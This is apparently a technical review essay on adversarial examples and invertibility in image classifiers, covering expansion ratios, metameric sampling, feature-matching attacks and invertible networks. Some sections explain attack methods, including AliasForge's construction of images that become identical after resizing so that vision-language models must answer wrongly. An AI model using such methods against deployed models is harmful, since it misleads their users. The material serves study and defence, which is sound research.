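In earlier work, *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016) also found autoencoders much harder to attack than classifiers. They tried to distort pictures slightly so that the autoencoder would reconstruct a completely different target picture. But variational autoencoders usually compress a picture into a short code, so a bottleneck doesn't by itself make a network easy to attack.

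The GAN results fit the argument less well than the autoencoder results. The untrained generator has the same dimensions as the trained one but shows little growth in r, so Badger attributes the growth to GAN training. Training might have made the generator more nearly bijective, but Badger gives no minimum output distance for it. The theorem on bijections also hardly applies to the generator, which maps 100 numbers to a picture. A continuous map into more dimensions can easily be injective, for example by copying its input and adding zeros, but it cannot be surjective if it consists of standard layers, because these cannot raise the dimension of a set. The generator is therefore far from a bijection, and the theorem does not imply that it must approximate a discontinuity.

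### A linear score with a high expansion ratio

Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples without assuming that the classifier is discontinuous. If a score is a weighted sum w·x of n pixel values, with weights of average magnitude m, then changing every pixel by η in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ηmn. With enough pixels, changes too small to see add up to a large change in the score. They trained a linear model of this kind to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on unaltered images and 99% on images altered by the fast gradient sign method with η = 0.25.

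The expansion ratio of a linear score is easy to calculate. The adversarial step moves the score by η‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights, and moves the input by ηn in the L1 distance. Its expansion is therefore ‖w‖₁/n. In a random step with normally distributed noise, most of the pixel changes cancel out. The score typically moves by about 0.8η‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the length of the weight vector, while the input moves by about 0.8ηn. The expansion is ‖w‖₂/n, so

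r ≈ ‖w‖₁ / ‖w‖₂.

For normally distributed weights this is about 0.8√n, or 22 for a picture with 784 pixels. The score is continuous, with the same slope everywhere. It is far from injective, because each of its values is shared by a flat, 783-dimensional set of inputs. So r can be high without either of the properties that Badger's argument connects.

Badger's evidence is that r grows as the step shrinks. For a linear score, r doesn't depend on the step size, but a little curvature is enough to make r grow this way. Suppose the output is tanh(10·w·x), where w has length 1 and w·x = 0 for the image. With η = 0.1, the adversarial step pushes tanh to its limit of 1, and r is only about 1.4. With η = 0.001 or less, tanh is nearly linear over both steps, and r is about 22. So r grows even though the output never moves more than ten times as far as the input.

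If a network is differentiable at x, r levels off at a finite value as the steps become very small, unless the random step leaves the output unchanged. We would need to know that value and the size of e_a itself to distinguish a very steep change from an ordinary slope. r can also fail to reveal a discontinuity, because a jump that affects all directions equally raises both e_a and e_n. Badger reports that r grew without limit in models with dropout, which switches off random units at each evaluation. It is not obvious why dropout should have this effect, since it changes the output whichever way the image moves.

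The number of outputs affects r even in linear maps. A map that copies its input has an r of 1. Ten scores with independent random weights have an r of about 4 under the usual classification loss, because the adversarial step can target only one combination of scores while noise moves all ten. A single score has an r of 22. Averaging r widens the gap, because with one output a few random steps barely change the score and give very large values of r, which can make the average several times the typical value. The discriminator, which has one output, would therefore have a higher r than an autoencoder even if both were linear.

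Bottlenecks have a similar effect. Consider a linear map that keeps k of n perpendicular directions and erases the others. The gradient of any loss on its output lies in the span of the k directions it keeps, so a step along the gradient keeps its full length. A random step keeps only about √(k/n) of its length. For 784-pixel images, a gradient step therefore ends up about 1.8 times as long as a random step of the same initial length with a bottleneck of 250 dimensions, and 2.5 times as long with 125, measured in Euclidean distance. The sign method and the L1 distance give smaller ratios, but the ratio is still larger for the narrower bottleneck. Badger may therefore be right that compression makes adversarial steps stand out from random ones, but a smooth many-to-one map is enough to explain this.

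Trained networks are not linear. A ReLU network is linear within each of many small regions of the input space and bends at their borders. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) finds that a line in the fast gradient sign direction crosses significantly more of these borders than a line in a random direction, and that an image and its adversarial version lie in different regions. The paper concludes that this refutes the linear explanation's basic assumption. The calculation still holds for linear scores, but it cannot fully describe a deep network.

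Training can also change a network's vulnerability without changing its number of inputs or outputs. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial MNIST pictures, and its error rate on adversarial pictures fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on pictures with random noise of the same size added left the error rate at 86% or higher.

### Other explanations

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that researchers have not agreed on the mechanism behind adversarial examples. They suggest superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions by letting the features overlap. Small changes along many overlapping features could add up to a false signal for another feature. Narrower layers would presumably force more overlap, so this hypothesis might also explain Badger's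 bottleneck result.

Salvatore and colleagues start from almost the opposite premise to Badger's, that networks are vulnerable because they merge too many inputs. The set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class has so many dimensions that an image of something else is likely to lie close to a member of that set. They found these excess dimensions in several types of network, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, and argue that robustness probably requires removing them. If they are right, making a classifier more selective about which images it labels as cats should help, whereas on Badger's account separating inputs better makes networks more vulnerable.

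### Badger's later account of invertibility

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) states that typical language models are not strictly invertible, because they consist of operations that merge inputs. They are still invertible on a finite set of inputs if each input produces a different output. Badger considers this condition almost guaranteed in practice, citing the 2023 measurements on images.

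In this restricted sense, the bijection is between a finite set of inputs and the set of their outputs. The map is surjective by definition, and it is continuous because the points of a finite set are isolated. The theorem about dimensions does not apply to such a map, whether it goes from 3,072 numbers to ten or from ten to 3,072.

Badger also proposes a practical definition, by which a model is invertible if someone can find a working inverse within about 24 hours on one H100 chip. To test this, Badger froze language models and trained a decoder network to reconstruct 512-token texts from each model's final internal state. The decoder got about 5% of the tokens right for models trained to predict the next word, compared with 4.7% for untrained models and 77% for one type of network trained as an autoencoder. A model can therefore give every text in a dataset a different internal state,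 and so count as invertible in the restricted sense, even when a trained decoder can recover almost none of the text.

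## Different images constructed to share an output

Badger found no two images in a dataset with the same output, but nobody had chosen those images to make their outputs match. If a classifier's ten scores were spread evenly and independently over their ranges, a random picture would match ten given scores to within 1% of the range about once in 10^17 tries. Even the 1.8 billion pairs of CIFAR-10 images would almost certainly include no such match. Adjusting a picture until it matches is far easier, because it means solving ten equations in 3,072 unknowns, and the network's gradient gives a direction at every step that brings the scores closer.

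About five months before the report on adversarial examples, Badger (2022) ran a search of this kind in *Depth and Representation in Vision Models*. The search adjusted random noise until a chosen layer of a ResNet-50 gave nearly the same output as for a target photograph. In an early layer of an untrained network, the distance between the two outputs fell exponentially while the distance between the two images grew. Badger concluded that many distinct inputs have approximately the same output there, and found evidence that training does not remove the effect in the deepest layers. These results are compatible with the positive distances in the later report, because the images the search found are not in any dataset.

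### Matching one image's features to another's

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, searched for near-collisions between photographs. They started from one photograph, the source, and altered it slightly so that a network's hidden activations came close to those for an unrelated photograph, the guide. Formally, they looked for the image I that minimises

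‖φ(I) − φ(I_g)‖² subject to ‖I − I_s‖_∞ < δ,

where φ gives the activations at a chosen layer, I_s is the source and I_g the guide. The constraint means that no colour value may change by δ or more, on a scale of 0 to 255. At δ = 10 the changes are barely visible.

The table shows how much of the original distance between source and guide remained after the search in CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier whose last hidden layer has 4,096 activations.

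| Limit on change per colour value (δ) | Last hidden layer, trained | Last hidden layer, random weights | Second convolutional layer, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 52% | 79% |
| 10 | 12% | 26% | 66% |
| 15 | 7% | 13% | 57% |
| 20 | 6% | 7% | 50% |
| 25 | 5% | 4% | 45% |

At the last hidden layer, the altered source was usually much closer to the guide than other pictures of the guide's class were to their nearest neighbours, though none of these results is an exact collision. In a test of 100 pairs with δ = 10, the network gave the altered source the guide's label in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's label.

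The search also worked on networks with random weights, so near-collisions are possible without training. The number of activations does not fully explain the differences between layers. The second convolutional layer has 186,624 activations, more than the 154,587 colour values in the picture, and the search came much less close to a collision there. However, a nearby layer with only 43,264 activations gave almost the same percentages.

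Sabour and colleagues also tested whether Goodfellow's linear explanation of adversarial examples could account for their results. They replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source and repeated the search. This search never closed more than about a fifth of the distance to the guide, so the full search must have relied on the network's nonlinearity.

The method failed for some handwritten digits and low-resolution images, where it needed changes so large that traces of the guide became visible. It also often failed at the last hidden layer of a network retrained to recognise photographic styles, though it easily matched that network's class scores.

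Salman, Shams and Liu (2024), in *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, obtained similar results with ImageBind, a newer model that represents pictures and text as embeddings of 1,024 numbers. They set no explicit limit on the pixel changes, but the changes stayed too small to notice. The search took about 3,000 to 25,000 steps, depending on the step size. Altered pictures of cats were classified as a dog, a tiger, a racing car, a panda and a zebra. Salman and colleagues describe the matched embeddings as almost identical, but they only plot the falling distance and rising similarity, and give no final figure to compare with the 5% in the table.

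A follow-up, *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models* (2024), reports that for any image in its dataset and any other class, there is a visually indistinguishable image that the model confidently assigns to that class. *Unaligning Everything* (2024) extends the method to match images with arbitrary text.

ImageBind maps 150,528 colour values to an embedding with 1,024 dimensions, so for any picture there are at least 149,504 independent directions in which a very small change leaves the embedding almost constant. Salman and colleagues found that the embedding moved about 100 times faster along the search direction than along random ones, and about 10,000 times faster than along the directions that leave it almost constant.

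In exact arithmetic, a close enough match can usually be made exact. If small pixel changes can move the embedding in all 1,024 directions, they can also close a small enough gap. In practice, rounding during computation limits how close the match can get, and storing the picture with whole-number pixel values would open the gap again.

These constructions provide less evidence about natural images. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) discusses an apparent contradiction in earlier work on SIFT, a hand-designed way of describing images. Some researchers had largely reconstructed pictures from their SIFT descriptions, while others had altered pictures so that any two had nearly identical descriptions. The paper suggests that both results can hold because the second requires adding noise that is very unlikely to occur in natural images. A map could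 therefore be injective on photographs and still have near-collisions just outside that set.

### Keeping the scores and replacing everything else

Jacobsen and colleagues produced exact collisions by calculation. They built a classifier F entirely from invertible steps, so its output has as many numbers as the picture. Some of these numbers, z_s, are the class scores, which determine the label. The rest, z_n, have no effect on the label. The picture can be recovered from the complete output, but not from the class scores alone.

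To construct a collision, they took the class scores from one picture and the unused variables from another, and ran the network backwards:

x_met = F⁻¹(z_s, z̃_n).

They call this metameric sampling. (Metamers are physically different mixtures of light that look the same colour.)

The two-input map F(a, b) = (a + b, a − b) illustrates the method, with the sum as the score and the difference as the unused variable. The input (3, 5) has a score of 8 and a difference of −2, while (9, 1) has a score of 10 and a difference of 8. Combining the first input's score with the second input's difference and solving for a and b gives (8, 0). This input has the same score as (3, 5) but is much closer to (9, 1).

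The same happened on MNIST and ImageNet, where each constructed image looked like the picture that had supplied its unused variables, although all its class scores came from a picture of something else. The ImageNet classifier had an error rate of 29.5%, close to those of standard networks such as ResNet-18 (30.4%) and VGG19 (28.7%).

Jacobsen and colleagues found the same problem in an ordinary ResNet-152, which has no exact inverse. They adjusted each picture for 3,000 steps to match another picture's 1,000 class scores, with no limit on the pixel changes. The scores matched only approximately, but the content of the two pictures could be completely different.

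The constructed images are recognisable, but a camera might not be able to produce them. Each combines one photograph's class scores with another's unused variables, which may never occur together in nature, and some have coloured artefacts. The images show that the classifier is not injective on recognisable pictures, but they leave open whether two real photographs share all 1,000 scores.

The unused variables contain almost everything needed to classify the picture. A second classifier trained only on them had an error rate of 0.34% on MNIST, compared with 0.39% for the original class scores. The usual training loss rewards a network for including enough information in the scores to identify the class, but doesn't penalise it for leaving other evidence of the class unused.

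To demonstrate this, Jacobsen and colleagues added a single pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that revealed the digit. A ResNet learned to classify all the training images correctly. When they removed the extra pixel from the test images, its error rate was 73.8%, even though the digits were still legible.

They then trained an invertible network to keep class information out of the unused variables. They trained a second classifier to predict the digit from those variables, and trained the main network to make those predictions fail. This raised the second classifier's error rate from 0.34% to 27.7%, while the main network's stayed at 0.38%. Replacing the unused variables now changed a digit's style but not which digit it was. On the test without the extra pixel, the main network's error rate was 34.7%, compared with 57.1% for an invertible network with ordinary training.

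This remedy is incomplete, since the second classifier was still right 72% of the time, while guessing among ten digits would be right about 10% of the time. It also doesn't make the class scores injective. There are as many unused variables as before, so each list of scores still has a huge pre-image. The aim is for all the recognisable pictures in that pre-image to show the same digit.

### Sensitivity and invariance

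Jacobsen and colleagues divide a classifier's errors into excessive sensitivity, or reacting to changes that should not matter, and excessive invariance, or ignoring changes that should matter. An ordinary adversarial example reveals excessive sensitivity because two close inputs produce distant outputs. An invariance-based adversarial example is an image that has the same output as another image, or a close output in approximate versions, although a person would put the two in different classes. The two inputs are typically far apart.

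A single mistake by a classifier can count as either an adversarial example or a near-collision, depending on which picture we use for comparison. If Sabour and colleagues alter a photograph of a car so that a network represents it much like a photograph of a dog, the altered photograph is an ordinary adversarial example relative to the original car and a near-collision relative to the dog.

Tests for one type can still miss the other. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019) demonstrate this in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, using points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. Their classifier decides which sphere a point is on by calculating its distance from the centre, but it ignores ten of the coordinates. It is nearly always right on random points, because those ten coordinates contribute only about 2% of the squared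 distance on average.

An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the coordinates the classifier ignores, and the classifier still classifies it as "inner". This is an invariance error. An attacker can also move a point along the outer sphere, making the ignored coordinates larger and the others smaller, until the predicted class changes from "outer" to "inner". This is a sensitivity error. The first attack works only on points that start on the inner sphere, and the second only on points on the outer sphere, so someone who tested only for sensitivity on the inner sphere would conclude that the classifier was perfectly robust.

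### A certified classifier that disagrees with people

Efforts to reduce sensitivity can increase invariance. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested an MNIST classifier that provably keeps the correct label for 87% of test digits under any change that alters no pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some changes within this limit turn one digit into another, which defeats the purpose of the guarantee because the original label is then wrong.

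To find them automatically, Tramèr and colleagues compared each test digit with training images of other digits, which they shifted and rotated slightly to find the closest match. They then changed the test digit towards that match, within the limit of 0.4. They also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with unaltered ones. At least 70% of them agreed on a new label for 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones.

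The certified classifier kept the original label for 96% of the automated examples, as its guarantee would suggest. But it agreed with the people's labels on only 60% of them according to the paper's introduction, or 63% in its detailed results. It agreed with people on 12% of the hand-made examples, about what random guessing would achieve. The proof behind the guarantee is correct, but the guaranteed label is wrong wherever the digit itself has changed.

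Less robust networks agreed with people more often on these examples. Among the automatically generated examples that had changed people's answers, an undefended network agreed with people on 51%, compared with 8% to 27% for five networks designed to resist small changes. Agreement fell as Tramèr and colleagues trained networks to resist larger changes. Choosing a different measure of distance would not easily solve the problem. The researchers prove that constructing a measure that always puts pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task.

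In these experiments, "same output" means the same label, not the same class scores. Every classifier gives the same label to many images, so the results show which images it groups together but not whether its scores determine the image. Robust training seems to have the opposite effect on internal representations. Tramèr and colleagues cite *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) for the result that, in robust networks, it is hard to find images of different things with nearly equal representations.

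### Exact collisions before the network

Some collisions arise before the picture reaches the network. Jacobsen and colleagues give the example of an MNIST classifier that first turns every pixel black or white, depending on whether its value is above 0.5. A faint 4 and a faint 1 with the same pixels above the threshold become identical, so no network can tell them apart.

Resizing can have the same effect. When images are shrunk to a fixed size, some different images must become identical, because there are more possible large images than small ones. *Certified Interface Aliases* describes AliasForge, a program that targets vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. It constructs pictures that collide in this way but have different correct answers.

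The method uses the fact that resizing software computes each new pixel by adding up old pixels multiplied by whole-number weights, then rescaling the sum. When one common version of bicubic resizing halves a picture's width, it multiplies eight neighbouring pixels by −3, −9, 29, 111, 111, 29, −9 and −3, adds the results and divides by 256. It then moves two pixels along and repeats.

Suppose we change four neighbouring pixels by 1, −3, 3 and −1. If they are the middle four of the eight, the weighted sum changes by 29 − 333 + 333 − 29 = 0. If they are the first four, it changes by −3 + 27 + 87 − 111 = 0. The other overlaps also cancel if the pattern starts at the correct one of every two columns. Multiplying the pattern by 20 makes it visible, and repeating it over several rows draws a short line that vanishes when the software shrinks the picture. In one example, one original picture contains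 three marks and the other contains two, so the correct answers to a counting question differ, but the resized pictures are identical in every bit.

AliasForge could construct collisions for 17 of the paper's 20 resizing configurations. Those 17 all shrink the picture by a whole-number factor. The other three use fractional factors, and AliasForge ruled out this type of construction for them. For example, with bicubic resizing by a factor of 1.5, any pattern that cancelled exactly everywhere except near the picture's edges would have to change some pixel by more than five billion brightness steps, and only 255 are available.

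All 45 pairs constructed for three vision-language models became identical after preprocessing, while none of 147 control pairs did. The paper compared the models' scores for 18 of the constructed pairs and found exactly the same scores for both images in each pair. A model that gives both images in such a pair the same answer must get one of them wrong. Further reasoning cannot help, because the model never receives the information that distinguishes them.

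The paper proves that if two pictures differ at all after preprocessing, some model could tell them apart. This includes near-collisions, such as those from patterns that cancelled only approximately after rounding, which left about 1% of the resized values different.

Photographs rarely have a size that the software shrinks by a whole-number factor, so accidental collisions of this kind are probably uncommon. Even resizing 200 benchmark images to a suitable size yielded only 48 pairs, and the added marks were clearly legible in eight. But the collisions involve ordinary stored images with whole-number pixel values, and changing the network's weights cannot remove them. The theorem that random weights almost surely separate all stored images therefore does not apply to a system that shrinks its images first.

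### Many inputs for one prescribed output

The methods so far copy an output from an existing picture. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) instead choose the output, such as a high probability for the digit 3, and generate different inputs that produce it. One of their two methods starts from a random image and runs a standard equation-solving algorithm for up to 30 steps. Different starting images can lead to different solutions, and the method works on any network with usable gradients.

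The other method works backwards through a network with fully connected layers and invertible activation functions. It first converts the desired probabilities into scores, which softmax determines up to an added constant. At each layer it undoes the activation function and then looks for an input to the weighted sums. If the layer computes Wx + b and its desired value is y, the method chooses

x = W⁺(y − b) + Ns,

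where W⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W, the columns of N span the directions that W erases, and s is a random vector. For the score a + b and a desired value of 8, the pseudoinverse gives (4, 4), and the random part adds a multiple of (1, −1). Every result, such as (5, 3) or (7, 1), has a score of 8.

Pattichis and colleagues' claim that this method generates all possible inputs for a given output is too strong for the version they tested. To keep the calculation stable, that version ignores directions that a layer shrinks strongly, which makes the inverse approximate. The random part can also require hidden activations that no input can produce, such as −2, because their activation function, SELU, never goes below about −1.76. The method therefore runs each generated image through the network to check the result.

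They tested both methods on MNIST classifiers, including two vision transformers with accuracies of 95.7% and 99.8%. The classifiers assigned every image they show a probability of at least 0.9 for the desired digit and at most 0.1 for each of the others, so the outputs match only approximately. The images generated for a single-layer network faintly resembled digits, but those for all deeper networks looked like random noise. This fits the finding by Salvatore and colleagues that the inputs a network confidently assigns to one class vary in far more ways than real pictures of that class.

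### What injectivity would exclude

If a classifier were injective on all pixel arrays, neither metameric sampling nor the resizing trick could produce two different pictures with exactly the same output. The classifier could still have near-collisions and ordinary adversarial examples. For example, the map that sends (a, b) to (1000a, b/1000) is injective on the whole plane, but it sends the nearby inputs (0, 0) and (0.001, 0) to outputs 1 apart, and the inputs (0, 0) and (0, 1) to outputs only 0.001 apart.

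A linear map stretches distances by a factor that is at most its largest singular value and at least its smallest. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that sensitivity depends on the largest singular value and the stability of the inverse depends on the smallest, and that neither value determines the other. Sensitivity and invertibility are also independent in image classifiers. *Exploring Adversarial Examples via Invertible Neural Networks* (2020) describes a classifier that is bijective from the pixels to its complete output and is 90% accurate, but still has ordinary adversarial examples.

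## Robustness when input size, output size or invertibility is changed

At least one network with as many outputs as inputs is easy to attack, which suggests that a mismatch between input and output dimensions does not cause adversarial examples. Experiments that change the size of the images or the number of outputs are harder to interpret, partly because the result depends on how one measures the size of a perturbation.

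### Networks that keep every dimension

Ordinary image networks discard numbers, for example by pooling. *i-RevNet* (Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon, 2018) replaced those steps with rearrangements. To halve a picture's height and width, it moves the four pixels of each 2-by-2 block into separate channels at one position. A 224-by-224 picture with three colour channels becomes a 112-by-112 picture with twelve channels, and both contain 150,528 numbers.

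The layers that do the computing are reversible too. Each one splits its input into two halves, a and b, and outputs b and a + F(b), where F is a small network. The input can be recovered from the output by reading off b, computing F(b) and subtracting it to get a. This doesn't require inverting F, so F can contain ReLU. For example, if F is ReLU, the input (3, −2) gives (−2, 3), because ReLU turns −2 into 0. Running the layer backwards gives b = −2 and a = 3 − 0 = 3.

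The bijective version of i-RevNet keeps all 150,528 numbers through 300 layers. Its error rate on ImageNet was 26.7%, compared with 24.7% for a ResNet-50 of similar size. A much larger version, which is injective but not bijective because it pads the picture with zeros, matched the ResNet's 24.7%. An accurate classifier therefore does not need to discard information in its hidden layers. i-RevNet discards it only at the end, where it averages each of 3,072 channels over 49 positions, applies ReLU and computes 1,000 class scores.

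Behrmann, Grathwohl and colleagues (2018), in *Invertible Residual Networks*, made standard residual networks invertible by restricting their weights. A residual block outputs x + g(x), where g is a small network. They kept the Lipschitz constant L of g below 1, which means that g shrinks the distance between any two inputs by at least a fixed factor. Two different inputs to the block then can't give the same output, because g's outputs for them would have to be as far apart as the inputs themselves.

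To invert a block with output y, one starts with the guess x = y and repeatedly replaces x with y − g(x). If g(x) = x/2 and y = 3, the guesses 3, 1.5, 2.25, 1.875, ... approach 2, and the error halves each time. The resulting network, i-ResNet, classified MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 about as well as ordinary ResNets.

The restriction also means that a block stretches distances by a factor of at most 1 + L, and its inverse by at most 1/(1 − L). With L = 0.9, these limits are 1.9 and 10. Over ten blocks they multiply to about 600 and ten billion, so a deep i-ResNet can still change steeply or map distant inputs to nearly the same output.

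### An invertible classifier under attack

Like i-RevNet, the original i-ResNet classifier ends with steps that can map different inputs to the same output. *Exploring Adversarial Examples via Invertible Neural Networks* replaces ReLU in the final stage with leaky ReLU, and replaces the averaging and the last linear layer with reflections, which preserve all distances. It also removes some zero padding. The output then has as many numbers as the picture, and only the class scores among them affect the label, as in the classifiers used for metameric sampling.

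They attacked this CIFAR-10 classifier in three ways. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats small fast-gradient-sign steps while limiting the total change to each colour value. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Colour values run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.0314 is eight of the 255 brightness steps.

| Attack | Accuracy | Largest change to a colour value | Euclidean length of the change |
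|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.00% | – | – |
| Fast gradient sign | 20.98% | 0.0314 | 1.73 |
| PGD | 7.71% | 0.0314 | 1.52 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 7.81% | 0.0135 | 0.085 |

Keeping the same dimension from the first layer to the last therefore does not prevent adversarial examples. The experiment does not show whether invertibility helps or hurts robustness, because the researchers did not attack a comparable non-invertible network.

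They also ran the network backwards from altered outputs. The attacks had changed both the class scores and the network's other outputs. Combining the attacked scores with the original values of the other outputs gave an image that no longer resembled the photograph, so the two sets of changes produced a convincing picture only when used together.

In another test, they changed the scores just enough to alter the label, then adjusted the other numbers to keep the output of the residual blocks as close as possible to the original. The picture moved by 9.6 and that output by only 0.06. Under PGD, the picture moved by 1.5 and the output by 23.9. Relative to the picture, the output therefore moved about 2,500 times as far under PGD. This network is very steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, like the map from (a, b) to (1000a, b/1000).

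### Whether the final step rescues the argument

A defender of Badger's argument could reply that the label still depends on only a few numbers. Even in a bijective network, the map from the picture to the class scores reduces dimension because it discards the rest of the output.

Ignoring some of the output numbers cannot create a steep change. If the class scores move by 5, the full output must move by at least 5, because the scores are part of it. The steepness must already be present in the bijective network, where the input and output dimensions are equal and the theorem about bijections doesn't require any discontinuity. In i-RevNet, the final averaging can only shrink distances, and the weighted sums that follow it have the same slope everywhere.

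A weaker version of the argument could still hold. Training depends only on the class scores, and learning to separate classes using a few numbers might make the earlier layers steep. This is a claim about training, so the theorem on bijections cannot support it, but one could test it by training the same bijective network with different numbers of scores. The weaker argument also cannot rely on the scores nearly determining the picture, since metameric sampling produced very different pictures with the same scores from networks of this kind.

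### Accurate classifiers with unstable inverses

i-RevNet's inverse is accurate in practice. The average relative error was about three millionths on ImageNet photographs and five millionths on random noise. However, when Jacobsen and colleagues measured how much the network stretches small changes to a typical photograph, 1,000 directions accounted for 80% of the total squared stretching, and 10,000 accounted for 97%. The other 140,000 or so directions hardly affect the output. A small error in the output could therefore become a large error in the picture, even though the rounding errors in this network did not.

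In their study of exploding inverses, Behrmann and colleagues point out that the usual classification loss does not penalize a network for having an unstable inverse. They trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with two kinds of reversible layer, additive and affine. The additive layers resemble those in i-RevNet. The affine layers also multiply half of their input values by a computed factor, which can be close to zero.

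| Layers | Penalty | Accuracy | Reconstruction error | Smallest singular value | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | None | 89.73% | 0.043 | 0.061 | 4,400 |
| Additive | Finite differences | 89.71% | 0.0011 | 0.087 | 26 |
| Additive | Flow | 89.52% | 0.00099 | 0.039 | 66 |
| Affine | None | 89.07% | Infinite | 0.0000000000019 | 1,700 |
| Affine | Finite differences | 89.47% | 0.00096 | 0.096 | 15 |
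| Affine | Flow | 89.71% | 0.0013 | 0.035 | 77 |

The finite-difference penalty takes a small random step from an input and penalises the network if the output moves far, then does the same for the inverse. The flow penalty adds a small amount of the loss used to train invertible image generators. This loss rewards a large sum of the logarithms of the singular values, which falls sharply if any singular value approaches zero. It also discourages large outputs. Either penalty made the affine network's inverse usable without reducing its accuracy.

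The last column matters for adversarial examples because the largest singular value is the steepest slope at an image. It varies almost 300-fold among six networks with the same kind of dimension-preserving layers and nearly the same accuracy, so neither the dimensions nor the accuracy determines how steep a network is. Behrmann and colleagues did not measure adversarial accuracy, so it is unclear how much the smaller slopes would have improved it.

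An attack on the inverse of an image generator trained on faces started from a training image and searched among inputs less than one brightness step away. It found some that the inverse reconstructed very badly, so a network's inverse can have its own version of adversarial examples.

### The same pictures at four resolutions

Changing the size of the input is another way to change the mismatch. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. This changes the number of colour values from 12,288 to 480,000 while the subject of each picture stays the same. They used three datasets:

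- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
- ResynthDB has 17,411 AI-generated pictures, and the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one.

For each dataset and resolution, they trained 16 models, pairing each of four network designs with no defence and with each of three defences. The strongest defence was usually adversarial training, which includes attacked pictures in the training data. They then looked for the smallest change to each picture that would make each model mislabel it. Their main measure, MSE₉₀, is the mean squared change per colour value enough to fool a model on 90% of the pictures.

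By MSE₉₀, larger images are much easier to attack. On VegSeed, MSE₉₀ for the most robust model fell 15-fold, from 6.67×10⁻⁴ at 64 pixels to 4.32×10⁻⁵ at 400, and the typical change to a colour value fell from about 6.6 brightness steps to 1.7.

The total Euclidean (L2) distance gives a different impression. It is the square root of the number of colour values times the mean squared change:

√(12,288 × 6.67×10⁻⁴) ≈ 2.9 at 64 pixels, and √(480,000 × 4.32×10⁻⁵) ≈ 4.6 at 400 pixels.

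The attack has to move the larger picture about 1.6 times as far. Each colour value changes less, but there are 39 times as many of them.

The most robust model at 64 pixels was an EfficientNet and the most robust at 400 pixels was a ResNet-50, so comparing them changes the network design as well as the input size. The table compares adversarially trained networks of the same design at both sizes.

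| Dataset and network | MSE₉₀ at 64 | MSE₉₀ at 400 | Total distance at 64 | Total distance at 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, EfficientNet | 6.67×10⁻⁴ | 2.19×10⁻⁵ | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| VegSeed, ResNet-50 | 2.42×10⁻⁴ | 4.32×10⁻⁵ | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Food-30, ResNet-50 | 3.16×10⁻⁴ | 5.68×10⁻⁵ | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB, ResNet-50 | 5.15×10⁻⁵ | 2.19×10⁻⁷ | 0.8 | 0.3 |

On ResynthDB, the larger images were easier to attack by both measures. The total distance fell for seven of the twelve models that took full-size images, while on the two photographic datasets it rose for all of them. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that resolution matters more when a classifier relies on weak cues, as it must when detecting traces of a particular image generator.

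The fourth design used CLIP, which always receives pictures resized to 224 by 224 pixels, so the network had the same number of inputs at every resolution. Its MSE₉₀ on VegSeed still fell tenfold between 64 and 400 pixels. Something other than the network's input dimension must explain that drop. For example, the classifier may have learned to rely on the finer detail in the larger pictures.

### Enlarged digits and random noise

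Whether a 1.6-fold rise in total distance means more or less robustness depends on the rise expected from size alone. In *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a b-by-b block of identical pixels, which adds no information. They proved that the best possible classifier for the enlarged digits can withstand exactly b times the total distance.

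The mean squared change needed to attack the best classifier is the same at every image size, because a classifier for one size can be adapted to another. A robust classifier for small digits works on large ones if we first average each b×b block of pixels. If an attacker changes the large digit by a Euclidean distance of bε, the averaged digit changes by at most ε. Conversely, a classifier for large digits works on small ones if we first enlarge them.

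In experiments by Shafahi and colleagues, networks for enlarged digits were far easier to attack after ordinary training. With adversarial training, the distance needed for an attack doubled each time the side length doubled, from 28 to 56 to 112 pixels. They conclude that the ordinary networks were weak because of their training rather than the higher dimension.

Random noise behaves differently. Suppose each pixel value is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and a classifier labels a picture "bright" if the average value is above one half. The typical distance from a picture to the boundary between the labels is about 0.29, regardless of the number of pixels. The sum of n values typically differs from n/2 by about √(n/12), and a step of length ε can change the sum by up to ε√n, so the step needed to reach the boundary is typically about 1/√12, or 0.29.

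Other ways of dividing up the pictures do not do much better. If a classifier gives a label to at most half of the cube of all possible pictures, the share of the cube that has this label and lies farther than ε from a different label is at most

e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

For ε = 1 this is less than 0.7% in any number of dimensions. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. So for random noise, the total distance needed for an attack doesn't have to increase with the number of pixels. If it stays the same, the mean squared change is inversely proportional to the number of pixels.

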